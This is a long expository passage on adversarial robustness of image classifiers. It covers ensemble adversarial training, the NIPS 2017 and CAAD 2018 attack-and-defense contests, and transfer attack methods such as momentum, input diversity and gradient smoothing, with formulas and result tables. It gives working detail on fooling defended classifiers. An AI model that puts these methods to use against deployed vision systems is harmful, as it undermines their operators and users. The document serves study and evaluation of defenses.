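Tramèr and colleagues also tried training on the new attack, R+FGSM. On MNIST, the resulting network classified more than 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly but only 18.0% of those from 20-step PGD. Other researchers later made training with random starts work by tuning the two step sizes.

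### Taking the examples from other networks

The degenerate solution is available because the same parameters play two roles. For a network with parameters θ, single-step training minimizes

L(θ, x + δ(x; θ), y)

where δ(x; θ) is the perturbation computed on that network. Changing θ can lower the loss by improving the classifier or by spoiling δ. Ensemble adversarial training replaces some of these perturbations with ones from another network, whose parameters φ never change:

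L(θ, x + δ(x; φ), y)

Changing θ cannot weaken δ(x; φ), so training can lower this loss only by making the network classify the perturbed image correctly. Because adversarial examples transfer between networks, perturbations from the fixed network are still a fair approximation to the worst case for the network being trained.

For each batch, Tramèr and colleagues chose the source at random from the network in training and two or three fixed, normally trained networks. As in the 2016 recipe, they replaced half the images with single-step examples. They trained three networks this way:

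| Network in training | Fixed sources |
|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Inception v3, ResNet v2 (50 layers) |
| Inception v3 | Inception v3, ResNet v2 (50 layers), Inception-ResNet v2 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 |

The network in training remained one of the sources, so it could still weaken a third or a quarter of the attacks.

In principle, the method needs less computation per batch than ordinary adversarial training. The fixed networks' gradients never change, so one can compute them once for the whole training set, and with two fixed networks only every third batch then needs a new attack. Tramèr and colleagues instead kept all the networks in memory and cut the batch on each of their 50 machines from 32 images to 16. Inception v3 also took 280 passes through the data to converge, compared with 187 for the 2016 network.

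### What the theory guarantees

Training against a few fixed attackers leaves open what happens with a new one. Tramèr and colleagues borrowed a result from domain adaptation, the study of models that learn from some sources of data and then face another. Call the training attackers A₁ to Aₖ and the future attacker A*. With probability at least 1 − η, every model h in the class under consideration satisfies

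| R̂(h) − R*(h) | ≤ disc(A₁…Aₖ, A*) + 2 · Rad + O(√(ln(1/η) / N))

R̂(h) is the model's average loss on N training examples from the known attackers, and R*(h) is its expected loss against the future attacker. Rad is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily the class of models can fit random noise. Both Rad and the last term shrink as N grows.

The discrepancy, disc, does not shrink with more data. Two models may agree more or less often on images from a training attacker than on images from the future attacker. The discrepancy is the largest such difference over all pairs of models, averaged over the training attackers. Tramèr and colleagues explain it in terms of how attacks rank models: if the training attacks do much more damage to one model than to another, the future attack should too.

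So the theorem applies only to attacks similar to those used in training. Nobody can calculate the discrepancy for an attack that does not exist yet, and an attack that works on a new principle may make it so large that the bound guarantees nothing. The proof also leaves out the clean images and the adversarial examples computed on the network being trained. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that stronger guarantees seemed out of reach on ImageNet and turned to experiments.

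### Results on transferred examples

For the main test, they computed attacks on three networks not used in training: Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet v1 and a 101-layer ResNet v2. They applied five methods (FGSM, iterative FGSM, PGD, and the step toward the least likely class with and without a random start) to each of these holdout networks and to all three together, for 20 attacks in total. The last column gives the error under the most damaging of the 20 attacks, at ε = 16.

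| Network | Training | Clean error | Own single step | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Standard | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Single-step | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, two fixed sources | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, three fixed sources | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Standard | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
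| Inception-ResNet v2 | Single-step | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Ensemble, two fixed sources | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training lowered the worst transferred error by about seven points on both architectures and raised the error on clean images by 0.4 to 2.2 points. Architecture mattered about as much, since Inception-ResNet v2 with plain single-step training had nearly the same worst transferred error (34.5%) as Inception v3 with ensemble training (34.0%). The best network, Inception-ResNet v2 with ensemble training, later won the first development round of the NIPS 2017 defense competition.

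Adding a third fixed source model had almost no benefit. It reduced the error on transferred attacks by 0.6 points, which is within sampling error, while the error on single-step attacks computed from the network itself rose from 30.0% to 43.3%. Tramèr and colleagues inferred that the method works mainly because it separates the attack from the network being trained, and only marginally because it adds variety.

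Their gradient measurements fit this interpretation. The approximation ratio rose from 7% to 13% with two fixed sources and to 18% with three, close to the 19% of an undefended Inception v3. Two gradient steps also became a stronger attack than a random step followed by a gradient step, as they are on ordinary networks.

The MNIST results were less uniform. With three fixed source models, one convolutional network's highest error rate on transferred adversarial examples fell from 29.3% to 14.5%. For a fully connected network, it rose from 32.5% to 38.6% with one source model but fell to 29.8% with three. That network's loss was already close to linear, so gradient masking had probably been less of a problem.

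Tramèr and colleagues also counted how many distinct directions around an image lead to an error. They looked for sets of perturbations at right angles to one another, each changing every pixel value by ε, that all fool the network. The perturbations in a large set cannot all align closely with the gradient. If k of them each have cosine similarity of at least a with the FGSM direction, then k · a² ≤ 1, so a ≤ 1/√k. With 100 directions, the highest similarity they can all reach is 0.1, and a perturbation with that similarity should raise the loss by a tenth as much as FGSM.

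An ordinary Inception v3 had more than 50 such directions for 30% of 500 correctly classified images. For the 2016 network, at budgets of 10 and above, the search found none for about 80% of the images and at least 90 for most of the rest. With ensemble training, only a small fraction of images had many such directions. However, the search follows the network's gradient, so it can miss adversarial examples that lie elsewhere, and iterative attacks found many.

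### No resistance to white-box attacks

Tramèr and colleagues stated that ensemble adversarial training does not withstand white-box attacks that take several steps or start with a random one. They omitted the error rates because they were similar to those of the 2016 network. They claimed robustness only to transfer attacks. They called white-box security the stronger and more desirable goal, but thought resistance to an attacker without the model's parameters was more tractable and still reasonable for a deployed system.

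Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) confirmed the failure in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Under targeted white-box attacks of up to ten steps at a budget of 16, the ensemble-trained network's accuracy was 1.3%, no better than the 2016 network's 1.5%. Kurakin and Goodfellow had also worked on the 2017 paper.

Reducing gradient masking does not make a network more robust to white-box attacks, because it gives the attacker more useful gradients. Liao (2018), in *Simultaneous Adversarial Training*, trained two networks to classify age from photographs of faces, each on the other's adversarial examples and never on its own. Afterwards one of them, a VGG16, classified 52.4% of the other's adversarial images correctly, up from 35.4% and close to its 56.3% on clean images. Adversarial examples made with the VGG16 fooled an undefended Inception v3 as well as before, so its gradients were still useful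 for attacks. Under a white-box attack, the VGG16's accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 7.2%.

White-box robustness was already possible on MNIST, but Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the dataset made it easy. More than 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are pure black or pure white, so rounding every pixel to black or white removes most of a perturbation. With this rounding, an ordinary network without adversarial training had at most 11.4% error under a white-box iterative attack with a perturbation budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues knew of no similarly simple step for photographs.

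### Could three holdout networks support the claim?

The attacker in the 2017 paper knows the target's architecture, training procedure and training images, but doesn't know its parameters and cannot query it. The attacker can train any other network and run any attack on that network. The experiment tested three such networks and five attack methods.

The sample of 10,000 images was large enough to keep the sampling error below one percentage point. Reporting the single most successful attack was also reasonable, because an attacker who never sees the target model's outputs cannot pick the best attack for each image.

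The sample of attackers was much smaller. All three held-out models were convolutional networks with ordinary training on the same data, and two were similar to source models used to train the Inception v3 models. Inception v4 was similar to Inception v3, and the 101-layer ResNet v2 was similar to the 50-layer version. In the theorem's terms, the test attackers had a low discrepancy from the training attackers. The Inception-ResNet model did best even though its sources included no plain ResNet, which counts in the method's favor.

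The choice of attacks was a bigger weakness. FGSM did the most damage in the transfer tests, and it is nearly the same attack used in training. The iterative methods transferred poorly, as they had in 2016, and attacking all three holdouts at once did not help. So the tests never included an attack that was both stronger than a single step and good at transferring. Tramèr and colleagues ran some extra checks. In one, examples from one ensemble-trained Inception v3 failed to fool the other, which covers an attacker who copies the defense but not one who trains a network differently.

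Kannan and colleagues computed iterative examples on a network trained with multi-step adversarial training, and the accuracy of an ensemble-trained Inception v3 fell from 66.6% to 47.1%. They suggested that the holdout tests had been too weak because none of the source networks had been trained this way.

Within months, *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) showed that better iterative attacks on ordinary networks could produce examples that transferred to adversarially trained networks after all. In April 2020 Tramèr and colleagues added a section to their paper acknowledging such attacks. The strongest they knew of, from *Skip Connections Matter* (2020), raised their best network's worst error on transferred examples from 27% to 78% at ε = 16.

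The three holdouts showed that ensemble training helps, and Tramèr and colleagues found in 2020 that it still improved robustness against the newer attacks. But the holdouts couldn't quantify its resistance to attackers in general. White-box tests had already found adversarial examples near almost every image, so the 27% measured how many of these the 20 attacks happened to find. The protection also fails if the attacker can read the target's probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that such an attacker could estimate gradients and use them to run R+FGSM.

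By 2020 they regarded multi-step adversarial training as the better defense against both white-box and transfer attacks. Even though the method has been superseded, the networks they released are still used to test attacks. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) includes the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 among the defended models it attacks.

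## The NIPS 2017 competition

Tramèr and colleagues had tested their defense on attacks they chose themselves. In 2017 Google Brain organized a competition in which independent teams wrote both the attacks and the defenses. It was part of NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, and ran from early July to October 1. Kurakin and colleagues explain in their report on the competition that researchers who propose a defense can hardly tell whether it is strong or just hasn't been tested against the right attack. Attacks from rival teams with a reason to break it would be a better test, though still weaker evidence than a proof.

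### Tracks, images and limits

The competition had three tracks: untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defenses. Teams submitted programs. An attack program received clean images and returned altered ones. In the targeted track, it also received a target class for each image. A defense program received altered images and returned labels. The organizers ran every defense on the output of every attack.

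Attackers could not query the defenses, so they made adversarial examples using models they already had and relied on those examples transferring to the defenses. Teams could check their scores in three optional development rounds in August and September before the final round.

The organizers collected photographs that had never appeared in a public dataset. They released 1,000 for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final. They labeled the photographs with an ImageNet classifier and checked its answers by hand, which probably favored easy images. *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (Zhang and Liang, 2019) reports 99.3% accuracy for an ordinary Inception-ResNet v2 on the development images, compared with about 80% on ImageNet's validation set. A good defense therefore lost nearly all its points to attacks rather than to ordinary mistakes,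 but its score is not comparable with results on the validation set.

For the final, the organizers split the secret images into 50 batches of 100 and drew a perturbation budget for each batch at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16. They told the attack program the budget and clipped any image that exceeded it. Each program had 500 seconds per batch on a machine with one Nvidia K80 graphics processor, according to *CAAD 2018*, Sharma, Le and Alzantot's (2018) account of their entries to a successor contest.

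The time limit did not cover preparation. A team from the company Preferred Networks used 128 graphics processors to train a network that turns a clean image into an adversarial one in a single pass. The network came fourth, with a median time per batch of 76 seconds, compared with 423 seconds for the winning untargeted attack.

### Average and worst-case scores

Let A be the set of attacks, N the number of images, Iₖ the k-th image and yₖ its correct label. The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The score of a defense d was its accuracy averaged over all attacks:

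average(d) = 1 / (|A| · N) · Σₐ Σₖ [ d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ ]

The organizers ranked the defenses by this number. After the competition they also computed each defense's accuracy against the attack that hurt it most:

worst case(d) = minₐ (1 / N) · Σₖ [ d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ ]

An untargeted attack scored a point for each image that a defense misclassified, and a targeted attack scored only if the defense classified the image as the target class. Programs that crashed or ran out of time on any image did not count toward their opponents' scores. Worst-case performance did not affect the ranking, so teams had no incentive to improve it.

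### The final standings

The final round had 107 defenses, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted attacks. The table shows the five leading defenses, the defense with the best worst-case result, and the organizers' strongest baseline.

| Rank | Defense | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
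| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 (baseline) | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winning team, TSAIL from Tsinghua University, put a trained denoiser in front of each of four classifiers and averaged the classifiers' outputs, as *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes. The runner-up, iyswim, randomly resized and padded each image.

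TSAIL also won both attack tracks, with an iterative method that accumulates gradients from step to step. Its untargeted attack fooled the defenses on 78.2% of trials, compared with 34.6% for the best baseline, plain FGSM. Against the most resistant defense, it succeeded on only 13.6% of images. Sangxia Huang's attack came second with an average of 77.7% and had the highest worst-case success rate of any attack, 34.1%.

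The best targeted attack scored 40.2%, and every targeted attack failed completely against at least one defense. Targeted perturbations hardly transferred between networks. TSAIL saw no transfer in its own tests, so it computed its targeted attack directly on several publicly available networks that defenders were likely to use. The 40.2% score therefore depends heavily on how many defenders had built on those networks.

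### How 95.3% and 11.8% fit together

Kurakin and colleagues also published raw scores, which count the images a program won. TSAIL's defense had 691,044 points and an average of 0.953164, and dividing the first by the second gives the number of trials:

691,044 / 0.953164 ≈ 725,000 = 145 × 5,000

Only 145 of the 156 attacks counted toward defense scores, presumably because the other 11 failed to process every image. An attack that fools a defense on all 5,000 images therefore lowers its score by 1/145, or about 0.7 percentage points.

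The most damaging attack on TSAIL's defense left 592 images correctly classified and 4,408 misclassified. Excluding it would raise the defense's average accuracy only from 95.3% to 95.9%. The defense made 33,956 errors in all, more than seven such attacks would cause, so it could average 95.3% even if a handful of attacks defeated it almost completely.

Many of the attacks were also weak. FGSM ranked 44th of the 91 untargeted entries, so about half the field did no better. At least 54 of the 145 attacks were targeted and therefore easier to resist. A defense got as much credit for resisting a weak attack as for resisting the winning one.

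One participant re-scored the contest using a method like PageRank, which ranks a web page by the rank of the pages linking to it. Under this scoring, the attack from Preferred Networks rose from fourth place to first, which the team took as a sign that it was especially effective against the top defenses.

Zhang and Liang tested the three leading defenses against the three leading attacks at ε = 8, using the 1,000 development images. They also tested their own simple defense, which adds Gaussian noise to the image and passes it to the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2.

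| Defense | First-placed attack | Second-placed attack | Third-placed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 87.3% | 44.1% | 33.8% |
| iyswim | 57.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |
| Anil Thomas | 54.7% | 27.7% | 61.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 69.1% | 66.3% | 69.1% |

In Zhang and Liang's tests, TSAIL's defense averaged 55.1%, far below its contest score. It did best against TSAIL's own attack, which, as Zhang and Liang point out, the team had trained it to remove. Zhang and Liang were promoting a rival defense, but their figures are consistent with the low worst-case scores in the official results.

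### From first place to 56th

The strongest baseline in the final was the best network from the ensemble adversarial training paper. Tramèr and colleagues had entered it in the first development round, where it came first of 70 defenses with an average of 95.3%, more than five points ahead of the runner-up. Its accuracy on the clean images was 97.9%, so the attacks had reduced its accuracy only slightly.

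They then published the model's weights. In the final, it ranked 56th and its error rate averaged 22.7%, up from 4.7%. Under the most damaging attack, it classified only 93 of the 5,000 images correctly.

The attacks had also improved over two months and the final used different images, so publishing the weights does not account for the whole decline. But attackers clearly used them. According to *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, TSAIL's untargeted attack computed its gradients on eight networks, including this one. At ε = 4, the team's targeted attack used only two networks and gave this one two-thirds of the ensemble weight. In their slides, the iyswim team (Xie, Wang and colleagues, *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*) remarked that almost all the top attack teams had targeted this network. Their own entry used the same network, so they regarded it as a defense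 under white-box attack. That goes too far, since no attacker had seen the entry's resizing step.

The contest had become a white-box test for this defense. The network's worst-case score of 1.9% is close to the 1.3% that Kannan and colleagues measured under a targeted white-box attack. In Zhang and Liang's tests, ten-step PGD reduced its accuracy to 18.4% at ε = 1 and 5.8% at ε = 4.

The release also helped defenders. According to Tramèr and colleagues, most of the top defenses in the final used their network in some form. Several of these kept much of their accuracy even though attackers had the network's exact parameters, because they changed the image before passing it to the network.

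### A median filter and a random perturbation

Yerkebulan Berdibekov's defense, erko, placed fourth and needed no training. It replaced each pixel value with the median of a 2 × 2 window, passed the filtered image to several public adversarially trained networks, and averaged their predictions. Berdibekov tested a version with four such networks against a variant of the Carlini–Wagner attack at ε = 16. His reported percentages are all multiples of 1/160, so he probably used only 160 images.

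| Networks used to compute the attack | Error without filter | Error with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Seven ordinary networks | 28.8% | 35.0% |
| The defense's own four networks | 100% | 39.4% |
| Nine networks of both kinds | 99.4% | 43.1% |

The filter helped greatly when the attacker had used the defense's own networks but hurt slightly when the attacker had used only ordinary ones. Under the attack on nine networks, it reduced the error of an ordinary Inception v3 only from 99.4% to 95.6%. Berdibekov therefore doubted that the filter was removing the perturbation. It may instead have changed the perturbation just enough to disrupt a pattern that depended on the exact parameters of the adversarially trained networks.

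Berdibekov acknowledged that these attacks were not fully white-box, since none of them took the filter into account. By the end of the competition, some teams had developed smoother perturbations that survived filtering, and the entry's worst-case accuracy was 29.2%.

Rafael Moraes's entry was even simpler. It randomly perturbed each image and passed it to the network released by Tramèr and colleagues. This raised the network's average accuracy from 77.3% to 87.2% and its worst-case accuracy from 1.9% to 53.6%, without changing the median running time. The entry had the highest worst-case score of the 107 defenses but ranked 24th.

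Attackers could compute the network's gradients but did not know about the random step. The Gaussian-noise defense in the table above works in a similar way. Zhang and Liang also tested this kind of defense against an attacker who knows about the noise, averaging the gradient over 100 random draws at each step of PGD. An ordinary Inception-ResNet v2 with noise then kept 57.3% accuracy at ε = 1, 29.9% at ε = 2 and 11.4% at ε = 4, the smallest budget in the contest.

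These figures do not apply exactly to Moraes's entry, which used a more robust network. When Zhang and Liang placed their own more elaborate randomization in front of that network, it kept 39.5% at ε = 4. Even so, much of the 53.6% probably came from the attackers not knowing about the random step.

### Unknown attackers and white-box attackers

Every score in the contest is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy:

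true robust accuracy ≤ worst case ≤ average

The first inequality can be very loose because the worst case reflects only one program. A defense's score could be even lower if it got credit for an image only when it classified every attacked version correctly, as some later contests required.

The average score overstates how well a defense would resist an attacker who knows nothing about it, because the average includes dozens of attacks that no competent attacker would choose. The worst-case score understates this resistance, because it assumes that the attacker picked the most damaging of 145 programs, which would take luck without querying the defense. A more realistic attacker would use one of the leading attacks. Tests by Zhang and Liang suggest that the top three defenses would then have classified between 28% and 87% of the images correctly at ε = 8.

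Kurakin and colleagues concluded from the 95% average that practical systems may be reasonably robust against attackers without access to the model. The contest supports this only for attackers of October 2017 who were facing unfamiliar defenses. It tested that situation more convincingly than earlier work had, because it used secret images and dozens of independently written attacks.

The attacks soon improved. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) repeated the contest's procedure on the top three defenses and three baselines. Its transfer attack succeeded 73.0% of the time on average, versus 66.4% for the 2017 winner. Sharma and colleagues used an attack network like the one Preferred Networks had entered. It fooled TSAIL's defense on 100% of the development images and iyswim's on 99.9%, though at ε = 32, twice the largest perturbation allowed in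 2017.

The contest mostly did not test white-box robustness, because attackers never saw other teams' finished defenses. The exceptions were baselines built from public networks, the strongest of which, an ensemble-trained model, had a worst-case accuracy of 1.9%. The rules required teams to publish their code, so researchers could run white-box tests on the other entries afterwards. Sharma and colleagues noted that by late 2018 other researchers had shown that neither of the top two defenses withstood such attacks.

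## Transfer attacks on adversarially trained models

Ensemble adversarial training looked strong in 2017 partly because the iterative attacks of the time transferred poorly. From late 2017, several teams found ways to make them transfer.

### Why plain iterative attacks transfer poorly

TSAIL, the Tsinghua team that won both attack tracks of the 2017 contest, measured how well attacks transfer between networks in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. At ε = 16, a ten-step iterative attack on Inception v3 fooled that network on all 1,000 test images but fooled Inception v4 on only 22.8%. FGSM fooled Inception v3 on 72.3% of the images and Inception v4 on 28.2%. The iterative attack's success rate on other networks gradually fell as the team increased the number of steps from one to ten.

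TSAIL compares the poorer transfer of iterative attacks to overfitting. In this analogy, the attacker trains the perturbation on the source networks and tests it on the target. Networks trained on the same photographs learn similar decision boundaries, but each also has small regions near an image where it makes errors that other networks do not. An iterative attack follows the source network's gradient at every step and easily ends up in such a region. A single large step is too coarse to find these regions, so it depends more on the boundaries the networks share. The remedies resemble those for ordinary overfitting: a better optimizer, more source networks and more varied images.

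### Momentum

TSAIL's attack accumulates the gradients from all earlier steps and moves along the sign of the total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The total g starts at zero. Dividing each gradient by its norm ‖·‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its components, gives every step's gradient the same overall size. The decay factor μ sets how much earlier gradients count. At μ = 0 the method is the plain iterative attack, and at μ = 1, where transfer worked best, it adds up all the normalized gradients. With T steps the step size is α = ε/T, so the total change to the image can't exceed the budget ε.

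Take an image with two pixel values, (100, 150), and let ε = 16, T = 2, α = 8 and μ = 1.

1. Suppose the gradient at the image is (0.04, −0.01). The absolute values add up to 0.05, so g₁ = (0.8, −0.2). The signs are plus and minus, and the image becomes (108, 142).
2. Suppose the gradient there is (−0.5, −1.5). The absolute values add up to 2, so the normalized gradient is (−0.25, −0.75). Adding g₁ gives g₂ = (0.55, −0.95). The signs are again plus and minus, and the image becomes (116, 134).

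A plain iterative attack would have used only the second gradient for its second step and ended at (100, 134), with the first pixel back where it started. Momentum kept that pixel moving up because, after normalization, the first gradient's upward component was larger than the second's downward one. Without normalization, the much larger second gradient would have outweighed the first, since the raw gradients add up to (−0.46, −1.51).

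On Inception v3, the direction of the perturbation changed less from step to step with momentum than without it. TSAIL suggests that this steadier direction helps move the image past small regions specific to one network. Another possible explanation, which TSAIL proposed but did not test separately, is that the perturbation is larger overall because it does not keep reversing. In the example, both attacks have the same ε limit, but the one without momentum ends up changing only one of the two pixels.

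Adding momentum raised the attack's success rate on Inception v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%, and the attack still fooled the source network every time. The ensemble-trained networks remained difficult to fool. The best attack from any single source network succeeded on 26.1% of images against an ensemble-trained Inception v3 and 15.7% against the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2.

### Averaging the logits of several networks

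A perturbation that fools several networks at once is more likely to exploit something they share. TSAIL combined its source networks through their logits, the raw outputs that a network then converts to probabilities:

l(x) = Σₖ wₖ · lₖ(x), where the weights wₖ add up to 1

The attacker computes a single loss from the averaged logits. Averaging logits is equivalent to taking a weighted geometric mean of the networks' probabilities and rescaling the result to add up to 1. The attacker can instead average the probabilities or the losses. When TSAIL attacked three ordinary networks and tested on Inception v3, the momentum attack succeeded on 87.9% of images with averaged logits, 83.3% with averaged probabilities and 81.9% with averaged losses. Averaging logits also had the highest success rate with each of the other three networks as the target.

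For the ensemble-trained targets, the team attacked six networks and held out the seventh. The table gives success rates at ε = 16, with 20 steps for the iterative attacks.

| Held-out network | FGSM | Iterative | With momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, two fixed sources | 15.4% | 18.6% | 37.6% |
| Inception v3, three fixed sources | 15.0% | 18.7% | 40.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, two fixed sources | 6.4% | 9.9% | 23.3% |

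Two of the six attacked networks were trained with ensemble adversarial training, so the attacker had networks with the target's defense. This assumption is fair because anyone could download them. Tramèr and colleagues had found that examples made using one ensemble-trained Inception v3 did not fool the other, but they had used weaker attacks.

### Random transformations

Sangxia Huang, who came second in the untargeted track, averaged the gradient over random projective transformations of the image. Such a transformation changes a flat picture as though the viewer had moved: it may shift, rotate, stretch or tilt it, but straight lines stay straight. With K random transformations P₁ to P_K, the averaged gradient is

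(1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓJ(Pₖ(x), y)

The contributions of a pixel change that raises the loss in only one exact alignment tend to cancel out. The remaining changes work in many slightly different alignments, so they are less likely to depend on details of the source network.

In the contest, Huang's attack nearly matched TSAIL's on average and performed much better in the worst case. In Zhang and Liang's tests, it also did far more damage to the three leading defenses, all of which altered the image before classifying it.

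Xie and colleagues turned the iyswim defense, which they had entered, into an attack in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*. At each step, with probability p, the attacker resizes the image from 299 pixels on a side to a random size below 330, then places it at a random position and pads it with zeros to 330. Otherwise the attacker leaves the image unchanged. The gradient passes back through the resizing to the original pixels.

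The attack by Xie and colleagues uses only one randomly transformed version of the image per step, so unlike Huang's method, it needs no extra gradient computations. With momentum, it still averages over many versions during the attack. Xie and colleagues also tried rotation and flipping, but resizing and padding transferred best. Raising p, the probability of transforming the image at each step, improved transfer but made the attack somewhat less successful on its source networks.

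They repeated the held-out test with the same seven networks at ε = 15:

| Held-out network | Iterative | Momentum | Diversity | Diversity and momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, two fixed sources | 12.9% | 22.8% | 36.3% | 44.6% |
| Inception v3, three fixed sources | 15.1% | 26.1% | 35.0% | 44.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, two fixed sources | 8.8% | 15.8% | 30.4% | 39.4% |

Diversity alone helped more than momentum alone on all three networks. But the momentum figures are far below TSAIL's for the same networks (22.8% against 37.6% in the first row). The budget was one unit smaller, and the step size and images also differed. It is hard to say which of these differences caused the gap, so comparing success rates across transfer papers is risky.

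### The 73.0% average

The same paper's best-known result is an average success rate of 73.0% on three contest defenses and three baselines, compared with 66.4% for momentum alone. Both attacks used the eight networks from TSAIL's winning entry. The individual results look rather different from the averages:

| Target | Momentum | Diversity and momentum |
|---|---|---|
| TSAIL | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| iyswim | 45.7% | 69.8% |
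| Anil Thomas | 46.6% | 64.4% |
| Inception v3, single-step training (2016) | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble training | 95.4% | 92.4% |
| Inception v3, ordinary | 98.7% | 97.9% |

The three baselines were among the eight attacked networks, so white-box attacks make up half of the average. On the three contest entries alone, diversity raised the average from 35.7% to 51.4%, much more than the headline gain of 6.6 points.

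Even the contest entries were partly known to the attacker. The attack used the iyswim defense's random resizing and network, so its 69.8% success rate is close to a white-box result. Anil Thomas's entry is a better test because it used other transformations, including JPEG compression, rotation and zooming. The attack's success rate against that entry still rose by almost 18 points. TSAIL's denoiser resisted four in five attacks.

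### The winning attacks of CAAD 2018

CAAD 2018, the successor contest, fixed the budget at ε = 32 and allowed about one second per image. Sharma and colleagues won both attack tracks, using a different method in each.

For untargeted attacks, time was the main constraint. TSAIL's momentum attack had time for only seven steps on its eight networks, and it placed seventh when Sharma and colleagues submitted it in a development round. They switched to a trained attack network of the kind Preferred Networks had used in 2017, which does its optimization in advance. Theirs was trained to produce perturbations at ε = 16, and they doubled those perturbations. It fooled NASNet, an ordinary network outside the eight used by the momentum attack, on 100% of 1,000 images, compared with 92.9% for the momentum attack.

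These perturbations erased fine textures and added patterns like the pieces of a jigsaw, and most networks classified the images as "jigsaw puzzle". To counter their own attack, Sharma and colleagues changed their defense to use its second choice whenever "jigsaw puzzle" came first, which raised its accuracy under the attack from 23.8% to 42.0%. The attack's success therefore depended partly on defenders not knowing that it tended to produce this label.

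Targeted attacks were harder. Even after 1,000 steps, TSAIL's targeted method succeeded less than 1% of the time on NASNet and on the iyswim defense. Sharma and colleagues added random resizing and padding of the image, as in input diversity. They also smoothed the gradient with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each component with a weighted average of its neighbors and gives the closest ones the most weight. The table gives targeted success rates after ten steps.

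| Attack | Inception-ResNet v2 (attacked directly) | NASNet | TSAIL | iyswim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 87.4% | 0.12% | 0% | 0.05% |
| With random resizing | 17.9% | 0.86% | 0.05% | 17.6% |
| With smoothing | 82.4% | 29.6% | 62.9% | 45.3% |
| With both | 72.7% | 45.9% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

Random resizing alone produced targeted transfer, reaching 71.5% on NASNet, but only after 1,000 steps. Smoothing achieved much of this transfer in ten steps, though Sharma and colleagues called its effect poorly understood. Their winning entry used both methods to attack five adversarially trained networks. It applied resizing at only half the steps to keep more of the white-box success.

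### Translation invariance

The translation-invariant attack of 2019 uses the same smoothing and supplies a reason for it. The attacker looks for a perturbation that works on many shifted copies of the image. Write T(x) for the image shifted by a pixels across and b pixels down, and w(a, b) for the weight of that shift. The averaged gradient is

Σ w(a, b) · ∇ₓJ(T(x), y)

Computing this directly takes one gradient per shift. The shortcut is to assume that the gradient pattern G, computed once on the unshifted image, stays the same when the image moves by a few pixels. The pixel at position (i, j) moves to (i + a, j + b), so its averaged derivative becomes

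Σ w(a, b) · G(i + a, j + b)

This is a weighted average of neighboring values, and with Gaussian weights it is exactly the smoothing that Sharma and colleagues used.

The assumption is questionable. If small shifts did not change a network's output, its gradient would shift with the image, and the average would equal the original gradient. Smoothing may work for the simpler reason that it gives the perturbation broader patches and less of the fine detail that a denoiser or a resizing step destroys first.

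Later measurements fit this second account. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested momentum attacks with and without translation-invariant smoothing. The smoothing raised the success rate from 17.9% to 25.4% on TSAIL's denoiser, and from 13.3% to 32.3% on DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model. It lowered the rate from 28.1% to 19.0% on Swin, an undefended network.

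### Nesterov steps and scaled copies

Two further attacks appeared in 2020. The Nesterov attack borrows a refinement of momentum from optimization. It computes the gradient at the point where the accumulated momentum is about to carry the image:

xₜ + α · μ · gₜ

In the two-pixel example, the second gradient would be computed at (108 + 8 × 0.8, 142 − 8 × 0.2) = (114.4, 140.4) instead of (108, 142). If the old direction is about to overshoot, the gradient at this later point allows an earlier correction.

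The scale-invariant attack averages the gradient over copies of the image whose pixel values are multiplied by different factors, making some copies darker than others. A network usually classifies a somewhat darker photograph the same way, so attacking each copy is like attacking a slightly different source network, without having to train one. Each copy requires one more gradient computation at every step.

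These methods change different parts of the same update, so attackers can combine them. One baseline in *Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2021) combines Nesterov steps, scaled copies, translation and input diversity.

### Why the 2017 networks remained targets

That paper tested its attack on four ordinary networks and the three ensemble-trained ones from 2017. The same three appear in the momentum and diversity papers, and researchers still used one of them in 2025. They probably remain in use largely because their weights are public and earlier papers provide figures to compare with. In 2017 TSAIL also regarded them as the most robust ImageNet networks it knew of. They can still serve as targets for transfer attacks even though they collapse under white-box attack, because a transfer attacker by definition lacks the parameters.

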